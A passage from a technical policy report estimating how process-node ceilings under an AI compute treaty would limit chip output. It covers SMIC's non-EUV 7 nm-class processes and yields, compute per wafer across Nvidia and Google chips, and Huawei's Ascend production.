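or about 2,000 wafers a month from a scanner that never stopped. With the 80 steps that Fedasiuk and Torres count in a modern 7 nm chip, the figure falls to about 1,500. Their estimate that Chinese fabs spend one and a half to two times as many immersion-scanner hours on each wafer as TSMC means that a given set of scanners turns out a third to a half fewer wafers. N+3 makes this worse, since M0 was coarse enough for double patterning on N+2 and now needs SAQP and its cut masks.

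The effect on the cost of a wafer is smaller than one might expect. Patel and colleagues estimated that making 5 nm chips without EUV would raise the cost of lithography by 55–60%. But lithography accounts for only about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer at that generation:

0.30 × 55–60% ≈ 17–18%

They rounded this to about 20%, not counting any loss of yield. Other estimates are much higher. Engineers told Asia Times in February 2024 that 5 nm chips made with immersion scanners could cost several times as much as those made with EUV machines. Both estimates could be right if the first is for the cost of a wafer and the second for the cost of a working chip, since a low yield spreads the wafer's cost over fewer chips.

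A figure of 40–50% also appears often in accounts of SMIC's costs. It comes from a February 2024 *Financial Times* report, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, in which three people connected to Chinese chip designers said that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for similar processes. The figure compares prices, which may be far from costs. Subsidies could let SMIC charge less than it spends, while customers who cannot go to TSMC have to accept whatever SMIC asks. SMIC's fabs ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and the company was raising prices, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. A Korean press report reposted by SemiWiki predicted a 50% premium for SMIC's 5 nm wafers, but it looks more like a repeat of the first report than separate evidence.

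### The yield estimates

SMIC does not publish its yields, and the public figures range from 10% to "good". Most leave out the size of the chip, which makes a large difference. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies that escape them is roughly

yield = e^(−die area × defect density)

Patel and colleagues heard from sources in China in 2023 that N+2 had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, twice as many as TSMC's N5 and N6. They dismissed the rumoured 10% yield, partly because different phones with the same Kirin chip performed very much alike. The Kirin 9000s measures 107 mm². The dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip measure about 665 mm², according to the research institute Epoch AI, and those in its successor, the Ascend 950, about 400 mm². The formula gives:

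| Defects per cm² | 107 mm² die | 400 mm² die | 665 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (TSMC) | 93% | 76% | 63% |
| 0.14 (N+2, by the 2023 estimate) | 86% | 57% | 39% |
| 0.24 | 77% | 38% | 20% |

The last row gives the defect density that would produce a 20% yield on the largest die. At that density, 77% of phone chips would still work, so a profitable phone business does not rule out very low yields on AI chips.

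The 20% figure began as a report about an older chip, the Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* doubted that this meant 80% of the dies were unusable, because Huawei could still sell many defective ones with the faulty cores switched off. In November 2024 Reuters reported a yield of about 20% for the 910C, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024). In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the yield had risen to nearly 40% from 20% a year earlier, and that the production line was making a profit for the first time. According to TrendForce, Huawei was aiming for 60%, the industry standard for similar chips.

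These figures fit the table well. The 2023 defect estimate predicts a 39% yield for the large die, and TSMC's defect density predicts 63%. The *Financial Times*' sources had said in 2024 that SMIC's 7 nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's. That would be about right if they meant AI dies, since 20% is a little under a third of 63%. But all these numbers come from unnamed people, some of whom may have heard them from each other.

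Other evidence suggests that SMIC may not have improved so steadily. DIGITIMES mentions reports from September 2024 that the 910B already yielded 50%. Morgan Stanley later expected a yield of only 30% for Huawei's AI dies at the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC-made dies in the 910C. If Huawei's figures included those dies, SMIC might have contributed little to the rise to 40%.

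Huawei's design choices may be better evidence of SMIC's yields than any of the leaks. When Huawei began to rely more on SMIC, it cut the size of its AI dies by 40%, probably to improve yield, according to Epoch AI. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the smaller die raises the yield from 39% to 57%. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise describes joining smaller dies in one package as the way for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

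Less is known about N+3. 3DTested quotes Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, who expects "significant yield challenges" because its wires are so close together. In late 2025 TrendForce still considered N+2 China's most stable and highest-yielding advanced process.

Yield affects the cost of an AI chip far more than the extra lithography does. If a wafer costs 20% more without EUV and has 0.14 defects per cm², 39% of 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 63% at TSMC. Each working die would then cost 1.2 × 63 / 39 ≈ 1.9 times as much as TSMC's. With a 20% yield, it would cost almost four times as much. A phone chip at 0.14 defects per cm² would cost only 30% more.

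### N+4, N+5 and the limits of immersion scanners

Forecasts of SMIC's progress have been roughly right about dates but too high on density. Jones expected SMIC to match the pitches of TSMC's first 7 nm process in 2023. SMIC's second process appeared that year, but the company did not match TSMC's gate pitch until its N+3 process. Patel and colleagues expected a "true 5nm" chip with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre in 2025 or 2026. N+3 arrived on time, but with a density of 113 million.

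Ahmad and Wagner have now sketched two further steps:

| | N+3 | N+4 | N+5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 54 nm | 53 nm |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 198 nm | 170 nm |
| Density (MTr/mm²) | 113.4 | 137.8 | 163.6 |
| Main change | – | One fewer M0 wire per cell, more SAQP | Contacts on the back of the wafer |

The projected densities follow directly from the cell sizes. For N+4,

113.4 × (57 × 228) / (54 × 198) ≈ 137.8

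so the calculation shows what SMIC would gain if it could make such cells. It does not show that it can make them at a usable yield.

SMIC's N+4 would be about as dense as TSMC's N5. SMIC would have to remove one of the five M0 wires from each cell and halve the gap between n-type and p-type transistors. The M2 wire pitch would shrink to about 35 nm, which would require self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). M1 would also need SAQP at a 36 nm pitch, unless SMIC widened the pitch to 54 nm and accepted less freedom in routing. Each change looks feasible alone, but Ahmad and Wagner expect the combination to take longer than the step to N+3 and leave less margin for error.

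For N+5, SMIC would need a different kind of factory process, in which it thins the wafer from behind, exposes the transistors and connects their power from that side. This would relieve the wiring on the front, where the M0 pitch could widen to about 34 nm. Lithography would become slightly easier, but almost everything else would be harder. After N+5, there is little room to shrink the gate pitch, since 48 nm has been the practical limit even with EUV, and Huawei plans to stack layers of logic instead.

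Epoch AI expects Huawei to adopt N+4 for a chip due in late 2028. TSMC began producing 5 nm chips in 2020, so SMIC would be about eight years behind, up from three years at N+1 and five at N+3. Epoch AI also expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

Many people in the industry think that cost will stop SMIC before physics does. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in January 2024 that SMIC could not make advanced chips in commercial volumes without EUV because "the yield is going to kill you" (Fortune, 2024). *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China's Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026) reports that the head of Zeiss, ASML's mirror supplier, took a similar view in July 2026. Both companies benefit if EUV looks indispensable, but *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also cites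 experts who think further steps are unlikely to be profitable, because of low yields, larger dies and rising costs. Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president, told Asia Times that SMIC could reach 5 nm with its existing equipment, at a very high cost.

SMIC has enough money to run expensive lines for a long time, even before any help from the state. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and profit more than double that of a year earlier. These results don't show that the advanced lines are profitable, because the products SMIC credited with the growth included power chips, specialty memory and controllers, most of which use older processes.

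Wennink's warning concerned commercial volume, but profitability is mostly irrelevant to a treaty because a government in a breakout would be buying strategic capacity. Douglas Fuller, an expert on China's chip industry quoted by Tom's Hardware, said of SMIC's 5 nm plans: "If money is no object, then it might happen." But money can't immediately replace lost scanner time or defective dies. If a state has a fixed number of scanners and can't buy more, extra exposures reduce the number of wafers it can process, and defects further reduce its supply of AI hardware. Multipatterning at 7 nm would still give such a state a real supply of chips, though a much smaller one than the same factory could produce with EUV. Each step beyond 7 nm offers about 20% more density, a gain that a modest loss of yield or throughput could cancel.

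### The process spreads to Hua Hong

SMIC may not remain the only Chinese company with a 7 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, on the government's orders. In March 2026 four people told Reuters that Hua Hong's foundry business, Huali, was preparing a 7 nm process at its plant in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*. The Reuters sources did not establish where the process came from, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* calls it plausible that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's.

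Huali reportedly began the work in 2025 with help from SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker, and was aiming for several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The US Commerce Department has moved to block equipment shipments to the site. According to TrendForce, Huali's website lists the fab as a 28 and 22 nm plant.

Huali is therefore a closer parallel than SMIC to a breakout from a 28 nm ceiling. If it meets its target, a 28 nm-class fab will have reached 7 nm production within about two years, probably with a recipe that another company spent much longer developing. A state that already had such a recipe when it joined a treaty could give it to its 28 nm fabs on the day it left.

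## AI compute per wafer from 28 to 3 nanometres

A state under a node ceiling could still make AI chips, but it would get less computing from each wafer. A wafer of Nvidia's H100 chips provides about 62 PFLOP/s (62 thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second) at 16-bit precision, before yield losses. A 7 nm ceiling would reduce that by a factor of two to three, a 16/14 nm ceiling by a factor of five to eight, and a 28 nm ceiling by a factor of 12 to 17.

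Compute per wafer is a better measure for a treaty than speed per chip, because a developer can make up for slow chips by linking more of them together, but a fab can process only a limited number of wafers a month.

### Dies, yield and speed

Chipmakers estimate how many dies fit on a wafer with

dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Nvidia's V100 measures 815 mm², so a 300 mm wafer holds

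86.7 − 23.3 ≈ 63 dies

The formula gives 62 A100 dies (826 mm²) or 63 H100 dies (814 mm²) per wafer. Real counts are slightly lower because the formula omits the saw lanes between dies and the unusable rim of the wafer.

The yield formula used above for SMIC, e^(−AD) with D as the defect density, assumes that defects land at random. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched. A common alternative, Murphy's model, allows for this:

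yield = ((1 − e^(−AD)) / AD)²

The choice of yield formula makes little difference here. At TSMC's reported 0.07 defects per square centimetre, an H100 die averages 0.57 defects, and the two formulas give yields of 57% and 58%. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the estimate for SMIC's N+2, they give 32% and 36%.

Nvidia can sell more dies than either formula predicts because it builds spare cores into each one. According to NVIDIA (2022), the full H100 die has 144 processing cores, which the company calls streaming multiprocessors, but the product uses only 132. A defect in one core therefore need not ruin the chip. If the cores took up 60% of the die, only defects in the other 40% would be fatal, and the yield would rise from 57% to about 80%.

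Putting the three quantities together,

compute per wafer = dies per wafer × yield × speed per die

For a processor with two dies, the speed per die is half the processor's speed. The comparisons below ignore yield unless noted. The largest Nvidia dies are nearly equal in size, so yield cancels out if their defect rates are similar. Mature processes often have fewer defects than new ones, so a ceiling would reduce compute per wafer by slightly less than the comparisons show. A fab that pushes its scanners to their limits, as SMIC does, would have more defects.

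### Nvidia's chips from 28 to 3 nm

Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best series for this comparison because they all have the same designer and the same manufacturer, TSMC. The figures for the first three chips in the table come from NVIDIA (2017).

| Chip | Process | Density (MTr/mm²) | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | PFLOP/s per wafer | Power limit | TFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
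| M40 | 28 nm | 13 | 6.8 (32-bit) | 0.6 | 250 W | 0.03 |
| P100 | 16 nm | 25 | 21 | 1.9 | 300 W | 0.07 |
| V100 | 12 nm | 26 | 125 | 7.9 | 300 W | 0.42 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 66 | 312 | 19.5 | 400 W | 0.78 |
| H100 | 4 nm class | 98 | 989 | 62 | 700 W | 1.4 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 4 nm class | about 125 | about 2,500 | about 79 | 1,200 W | 2.1 |
| Rubin | 3 nm | about 210 | 4,000 | about 130 | 1,800 W | 2.2 |

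The densities here are transistor counts divided by die area, so they are lower than the Bohr figures quoted for whole processes.

NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 advertises 1,979 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip work when half the numbers in a model are zero in a regular pattern. Developers seldom train large models this way. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high, at 989 TFLOP/s.

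Blackwell and Rubin each join two large dies in one package. NVIDIA gives transistor counts of 208 billion for Blackwell Ultra and 336 billion for Rubin. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each Rubin die at around 800 mm², so a wafer yields enough dies for about 32 GPUs. Rubin's 16-bit speed comes from a preliminary NVIDIA datasheet. NVIDIA's comparisons assume 1,800 W per GPU. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's 16-bit speed at about 1.6 times GB200's, which implies about 2.5 PFLOP/s for GB200.

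Speed per GPU overstates recent progress in chipmaking. Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits but uses twice as much silicon, so it is only about twice as fast per wafer.

### How much of the gain came from the process

Between the V100 and the H100, transistor density rose by a factor of 3.8 and speed by 7.9. Three changes account for the speed. The number of cores in use rose from 80 to 132. Each core went from 1,024 to 4,096 operations per clock cycle. The clock rose from 1.53 GHz to about 1.83 GHz, the rate implied by the H100's rated speed. Multiplying the ratios gives

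1.65 × 4 × 1.2 ≈ 7.9

The extra cores and the wider cores needed more transistors, and the denser process supplied 3.8 times as many in the same area. The rest of the gain came from a faster clock and from designers getting more arithmetic out of each transistor:

3.8 (density) × 1.2 (clock) × 1.7 (design) ≈ 7.9

NVIDIA attributes the H100's higher clock to TSMC's process, so the process contributed a factor of about 4.5 and design a factor of about 1.7. These contributions are hard to separate completely because the H100 also draws much more power to reach its speed.

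Almost all of the design gain came in the second step, from the A100 to the H100. The V100 and A100 both deliver just under 6 TFLOP/s per billion transistors, while the H100 delivers more than 12. The move from 12 nm to 7 nm therefore raised speed almost exactly in line with density.

Power efficiency improved more slowly than density. Speed per watt rose by a factor of 3.4 from the V100 to the H100, while power per square millimetre more than doubled. Ahmad and Wagner explain that chipmakers could lower voltage in proportion to transistor size only until the mid-2000s. A newer process still lets a chip run at a given speed on a lower voltage, and this is a large part of what a state would lose under a process-node ceiling.

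The step from the P100 to the V100 shows how much a better design can do with almost the same process. The V100 uses TSMC's 12 nm process, a refinement of the 16 nm process used for the P100, and has only 3% more transistors per square millimetre. Yet its 16-bit speed per wafer is about four times as high, mainly because Nvidia added tensor cores. These circuits only multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the results, the operation on which neural networks spend most of their time.

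The P100 and V100 also show that node names can separate chips with almost the same transistor density. A treaty that banned everything below "14 nm" would forbid the V100, which has 25.9 million transistors per square millimetre, and allow the P100, which has 25.1 million. A limit on measured density would do the same only if it fell between those two figures.

### Google's matrix chips on 28 and 16 nm

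Nvidia's M40 has no matrix circuits, so it performs far below what 28 nm allows. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which the company began using in 2015, shows what a specialised design can achieve with the same generation of manufacturing. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017) describes the chip.

The chip has a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. Each one multiplies two 8-bit integers, adds the result to a running total from its neighbour and passes the total on. Because numbers flow directly from one multiplier to the next, the chip rarely has to fetch them from memory or store them again, which saves both space and energy. A multiplication and an addition count as two operations, so at 700 MHz the speed is

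256 × 256 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

Google says only that the die is less than half the size of a 662 mm² Intel processor. At 331 mm², about 177 dies fit on a wafer, and together they perform 16 thousand trillion operations per second. A wafer of H100s performs 125 thousand trillion on 8-bit integers, less than eight times as many, although the H100 is several generations newer.

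But the first TPU could only run trained models. It calculated with integers, while developers normally train with floating-point numbers, which cover a much wider range. When both inputs had 16 bits, it ran at a quarter of its full speed, or about 4,000 trillion operations per second per wafer.

TPU v3, made on 16 nm, could train models as well as run them. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi et al., 2021) gives its speed as 123 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, its die size as less than 700 mm² and its power limit as 450 W. About 76 dies fit on a wafer, for a total of 9.3 PFLOP/s per wafer, slightly more than the V100.

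TPU v3 also offers a way to estimate what a training chip could do on 28 nm. From the M40 to the P100, density rose by a factor of 1.9 and the clock by 1.3. Undoing both changes takes TPU v3 down to

9.3 / (1.9 × 1.3) ≈ 3.7 PFLOP/s per wafer

Applying the same method to the H100's design, which uses its transistors more efficiently, gives about 5 PFLOP/s. These two estimates and the first TPU's figure of about 4 for 16-bit integers come from quite different chips, so a range of 4 to 5 PFLOP/s for 28 nm looks reasonable.

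Nvidia's M40 reaches only 0.6, though at 32 bits. Treaty drafters who based their estimate on general-purpose 28 nm GPUs would therefore expect a much larger cut than the ceiling could deliver. The gap between those GPUs and the TPU came from design, which a node ceiling does not restrict. However, that gain is available only once, because a designer who has already filled the die with multipliers has fewer easy improvements left.

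### Number formats

A number with fewer bits needs smaller circuits and less memory. On the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed. NVIDIA (2022) claims in its H100 whitepaper that the chip has about six times the computing power of the A100, but this figure includes that doubling because it compares 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 with 16-bit arithmetic on the A100. When both chips use 16 bits, the H100 is only 3.2 times as fast.

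Rubin widens the gap further. According to NVIDIA, it reaches 17.5 PFLOP/s in 8-bit floating point and 35 PFLOP/s in 4-bit, compared with 4 PFLOP/s in 16-bit. A wafer of Rubins is 2.1 times as fast as a wafer of H100s at 16 bits and 4.5 times as fast at 8 bits.

A treaty that limited compute per wafer would have to specify the exact number format, not just the number of bits. Nvidia cut back the circuits for 8-bit integers on Rubin, so it performs only 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second. By that measure, a Rubin wafer manages about 8 thousand trillion operations per second, half as many as a wafer of Google's first TPU. Inspectors should preferably test several formats, because a designer could leave out the circuits for any single format they measured.

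Low-precision arithmetic depends more on design and software than on the manufacturing process. A state restricted to 28 nm could also build 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point circuits and gain speed from them. Comparing Rubin at 8 bits with a V100 at 16 bits would therefore overstate the ceiling's effect, because designers could mostly remove the difference due to precision.

### Memory bandwidth and usable speed

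A processor can work only as fast as numbers arrive from memory. This limit matters most when a language model generates text for a few users at a time, because the chip must read the model's numbers from memory again for every new word or part of a word.

Older chips are less far behind in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed. NVIDIA lists 900 GB/s of memory bandwidth for the V100, and the H100 has 3,350 GB/s. Per wafer, the H100 has 3.7 times the V100's bandwidth but 7.9 times its arithmetic speed. For text generation limited by memory bandwidth, a 16/14 nm ceiling might therefore reduce output per wafer by a factor about half as large as the arithmetic speeds suggest.

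The bandwidth also comes largely from HBM, which a ceiling on logic would not cover. The P100 used an early version of it in 2016. A state under a ceiling could attach newer memory to an old processor if its engineers could make the connecting circuits fast enough. Slow memory held back Google's first TPU, which used ordinary memory with only 34 GB/s of bandwidth. On five of the six applications that Jouppi and colleagues tested in 2017, it ran at less than a sixth of its peak speed. They estimated that the graphics memory GPUs of the time used would have tripled its speed in practice.

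Large training runs also fall well short of peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Three published runs give a sense of the difference:

| Training run | Chips | TFLOP/s per chip in practice | Share of peak | PFLOP/s per wafer in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (2019) | 512 V100s | 29.5 | 24% | 1.9 |
| Megatron-LM (2021) | 3,072 A100s | 163 | 52% | 10 |
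| Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 H100s | about 400 | about 40% | 25 |

The first two come from Nvidia researchers, Shoeybi and colleagues (2019) and Narayanan and colleagues (2021), and the third from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In practice, an H100 wafer did 13 times as much work as a V100 wafer, compared with eight times in theory, but only 2.5 times as much as an A100 wafer, compared with 3.2 in theory.

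The V100 run probably exaggerates the effect of the older process, since training software has improved much since 2019. If V100s could now reach 40% of their peak, the ratio would return to eight. But a state that needs eight times as many chips must also connect them, and each V100 has a third of the H100's bandwidth to neighbouring chips. For the largest training runs, the V100's disadvantage is therefore probably somewhat greater than the peak figures indicate.

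### Compute lost at each ceiling

The table shows how many times more computing a modern wafer provides than a wafer made under each ceiling.

| Ceiling | 16-bit PFLOP/s per wafer | H100 advantage, 16 bits | Rubin advantage, 16 bits | Rubin advantage, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 20–32 | 2–3 times | 4–7 times | 9–15 times |
| 16/14 nm | 8–14 | 5–8 times | 9–16 times | 21–36 times |
| 28 nm | 4–5 | 12–17 times | 25–35 times | 35–75 times |

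For 7 and 16/14 nm, the low end of each speed range is the speed of a chip that Nvidia sold, the A100 and the V100 respectively. This section counts the V100's process as 16/14 nm because its density is almost the same. The high end is an estimate of the H100 design's speed if it were made on the older process, with the density and clock speed of the A100 or V100. Google's TPU v4, a 275 TFLOP/s chip made at 7 nm with a die smaller than 600 mm², comes to about 25 PFLOP/s per wafer, near the middle of the 7 nm range.

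The last column assumes that the older chips would run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. For 28 nm, the best case is the first TPU, which used integers. Rubin more than doubles its speed with the shorter format, and a state that copied its circuits would narrow the gap. The gap could shrink to roughly the difference in density, a factor of about 16 at 28 nm, 8 at 16/14 nm and 3 at 7 nm, plus any loss from a slower clock.

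A 7 nm ceiling that allowed processes like SMIC's N+3 would reduce compute per wafer by less, before yield losses. The H100 achieves about 70% of the density that the Bohr metric gives for TSMC's 5 nm process. A GPU that achieved the same percentage on N+3 would have about 81 million transistors per square millimetre and deliver up to 40 PFLOP/s per wafer. But if its defect rate were the 0.14 estimated for N+2, yield losses would bring the H100's advantage in compute per wafer back to almost three times.

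The relevant column depends on which states accept the ceiling. If only some do, the others will keep improving their chips and the gap will continue to grow, as it did from the H100 to Rubin. If every state accepts it, designers will slowly recover part of the loss on the permitted process, and nobody will be using Rubin's successors.

### Matching 10,000 H100 wafers

At a yield of 57%, 10,000 H100 wafers provide about 356,000 GPUs with a combined 16-bit speed of roughly 352,000 PFLOP/s. At their rated limit, the GPUs alone would draw 250 megawatts. Matching them under each ceiling, with the same yield, would take:

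| Process | Wafers | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (4 nm class) | 10,000 | 0.25 GW |
| 7 nm | 20,000–32,000 | about 0.45 GW |
| 16/14 nm | 45,000–79,000 | 0.8–1.3 GW |
| 28 nm | 120,000–170,000 | 1.1–1.7 GW |

The power figures are based on the efficiency of the A100 for 7 nm, and of the V100 and TPU v3 for 16/14 nm. For 28 nm, power per operation is assumed to be 1.3 times that at 16/14 nm, which is the ratio between the M40 and the P100.

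Rated power limits are only a rough guide to electricity use. Google measured at most 192 W on TPU v4 in production. If the chip ran at peak speed on that power, it would be about as efficient as an H100 at full speed and full power. Production work rarely reaches peak speed, so this comparison overstates the TPU's efficiency, but 0.45 GW may well be too high for a good 7 nm design.

A data centre also needs electricity for cooling, networking and other processors. NVIDIA expects a 100-megawatt site to hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs. That is 2.5 kW per GPU, about 1.4 times the 1.8 kW the chip itself uses. With the same overhead, the H100s would need a site of about 350 megawatts, and 28 nm chips would need 1.5 to 2.3 gigawatts.

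A state short of electricity could make more wafers and run the chips more slowly. In NVIDIA's whitepaper, a version of the H100 with fewer active cores and half the power limit delivered 65% of the performance on ten applications. If V100-class chips responded the same way, the state could cut their total power from 0.85 GW to about 0.65 GW by making about 120,000 wafers instead of 79,000.

Existing fabs could easily supply the wafers. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, forecast in its *World Fab Forecast* that fabs could process 15 million wafers a month at 8 to 45 nm in 2025. SEMI counts in 200 mm wafers, and a 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so that equals about 6.7 million 300 mm wafers. Even 170,000 wafers would be less than 3% of one month's capacity. Much of that capacity makes memory or uses processes unsuited to large processors, but if only a tenth could switch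 to AI chips, processing the 170,000 wafers would still take only about a week.

The hardware needed beyond the wafers would be harder to supply. At the same yield, 79,000 wafers would become about 2.8 million V100-class chips, eight times the number of H100s. Each chip would need its own package and memory, and a place in a server and a network. An AI developer would have to buy and maintain all of this, and more parts would fail during a long training run.

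As the target grows, electricity becomes an even tighter constraint relative to wafer supply. Matching the compute from 100,000 H100 wafers a year on 28 nm would take 1.2 to 1.7 million wafers, or 100,000 to 140,000 a month. A large chipmaking country could make that many, although they would displace other products. The resulting chips would need 15 to 23 gigawatts of new data-centre power every year, compared with 3.5 gigawatts for the H100s. At that scale, a 28 nm ceiling would limit a state mainly through the power plants, buildings and memory it could add. Outsiders can also see these additions more easily than a change in what an existing fab makes.

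## Huawei's AI accelerators under a ceiling

Huawei is the closest real example of an AI chip designer working under a 7 nm ceiling. Export controls have cut it off from TSMC, so it increasingly depends on SMIC's 7 nm-class processes. It compensates for slow chips by putting more silicon in each package and linking more packages together, and it plans to stack logic dies. Its record overstates what a state could do alone, because until 2025 most of its AI chips contained foreign dies and memory.

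### The Ascend line

Huawei sells its AI processors under the name Ascend. Huawei executive Eric Xu described the plans for the 950 and later chips in a keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), and Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the chips' memory.

| Chip | Year | Process | Logic dies | Speed (PFLOP/s) | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 2023 | 7 nm class | 1 | about 0.4 at 16 bits | 64 GB | – |
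| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 7 nm class | 2 of 665 mm² | 0.78 at 16 bits | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | SMIC N+3 | 2 of 400 mm² | 1 at 8 bits, 2 at 4 bits | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | SMIC N+3 | 2 of 400 mm² | 1 at 8 bits, 2 at 4 bits | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | SMIC N+3 | – | 2 at 8 bits, 4 at 4 bits | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | Probably N+4 | – | 4 at 8 bits, 8 at 4 bits | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
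| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4 nm class | 2 of about 830 mm² | about 5 at 8 bits, 13.5 at 4 bits | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | 2 of about 800 mm² | 17.5 at 8 bits, 35 at 4 bits | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |

The 910C's speed is Huawei's 300 PFLOP/s rating for a 384-chip system divided by 384, which is 79% of an H100's speed at 16 bits. Notebookcheck puts the chip at only about half an H100's performance. The 910B figure assumes that its one die runs half as fast as the 910C's two.

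The 950 is probably slower at 16-bit precision than the 910C, the chip it replaces. If it follows the usual pattern and runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, it reaches 0.5 PFLOP/s, compared with 0.78 for the 910C. Huawei accepted this when it cut the area of each die by 40% to suit SMIC's yields, but it added support for 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, which the 910C lacks.

The smaller die makes better use of each wafer. By the method used above for Nvidia's chips, a wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², which together deliver

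143 × 0.25 PFLOP/s ≈ 36 PFLOP/s at 16 bits

before yield losses. This is close to the estimate of up to 40 for an H100-style design on N+3. If N+3 has the 0.14 defects per square centimetre estimated for N+2, 57% of the dies work, the same share as for an H100 with twice the area and half the defect density. An H100 wafer therefore delivers only about 1.7 times as much as a wafer of Ascend 950s.

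At 4 bits, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, but it contains about 2.1 times as much logic silicon, so it is about 3.2 times as fast per square millimetre. Nvidia's Rubin is 17.5 times as fast per chip as the Ascend 950. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT, the B300 would provide 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

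In September 2026 Huawei moved up the launch of its next AI chips. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter, according to *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR will also have twice the 4-bit speed first planned. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same N+3 process as the 950. If it does, a node ceiling at that level would not have prevented the doubling in speed.

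### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 agree closely. Epoch AI puts it at 800,000 chips. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024, according to The Decoder, and the market researcher IDC counted 812,000 sold in China.

Much less of this output was made in China than the totals suggest. In 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, in breach of US export controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that the resulting stockpile held 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the single-die 910B and 1.05 million of the two-die 910C. That is more than all the chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Fedasiuk and Torres say that most of the 2025 chips came from this stockpile.

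At TSMC's defect density, a wafer yields about 50 working dies of 665 mm², so a stockpile of 2.9 million would take about 58,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be able to make almost that many advanced wafers per month by the end of 2025. A state expecting a ceiling could stockpile a year or two's supply of AI dies in a few months, and finished dies are small and easy to hide. A treaty would therefore need to count dies already made as well as those that fabs make afterwards.

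For 2026 the estimates conflict. Fedasiuk and Torres cite a Huawei target of 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 two-die chips. Epoch AI instead estimates 1.5 million finished chips, which would need 3 million dies:

| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Cheaper, slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
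| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Leftover TSMC dies could explain part of the difference. Even if all the 910Cs used them, SMIC would still have to make about 2.1 million dies for the 950s. Huawei may have raised its target, or the reports may have used "die" to mean a finished chip. Epoch AI's figure matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but Notebookcheck gives a limit of about a million 910Cs.

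China's share of AI computing power depends on how it is measured. IDC found that Chinese companies supplied 41% of the roughly 4 million AI accelerators sold in China in 2025, and Nvidia 55%. But Chinese chips are slower, and Nvidia sells most of its chips elsewhere. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's capacity at 1–2% of the US-led chip industry's.

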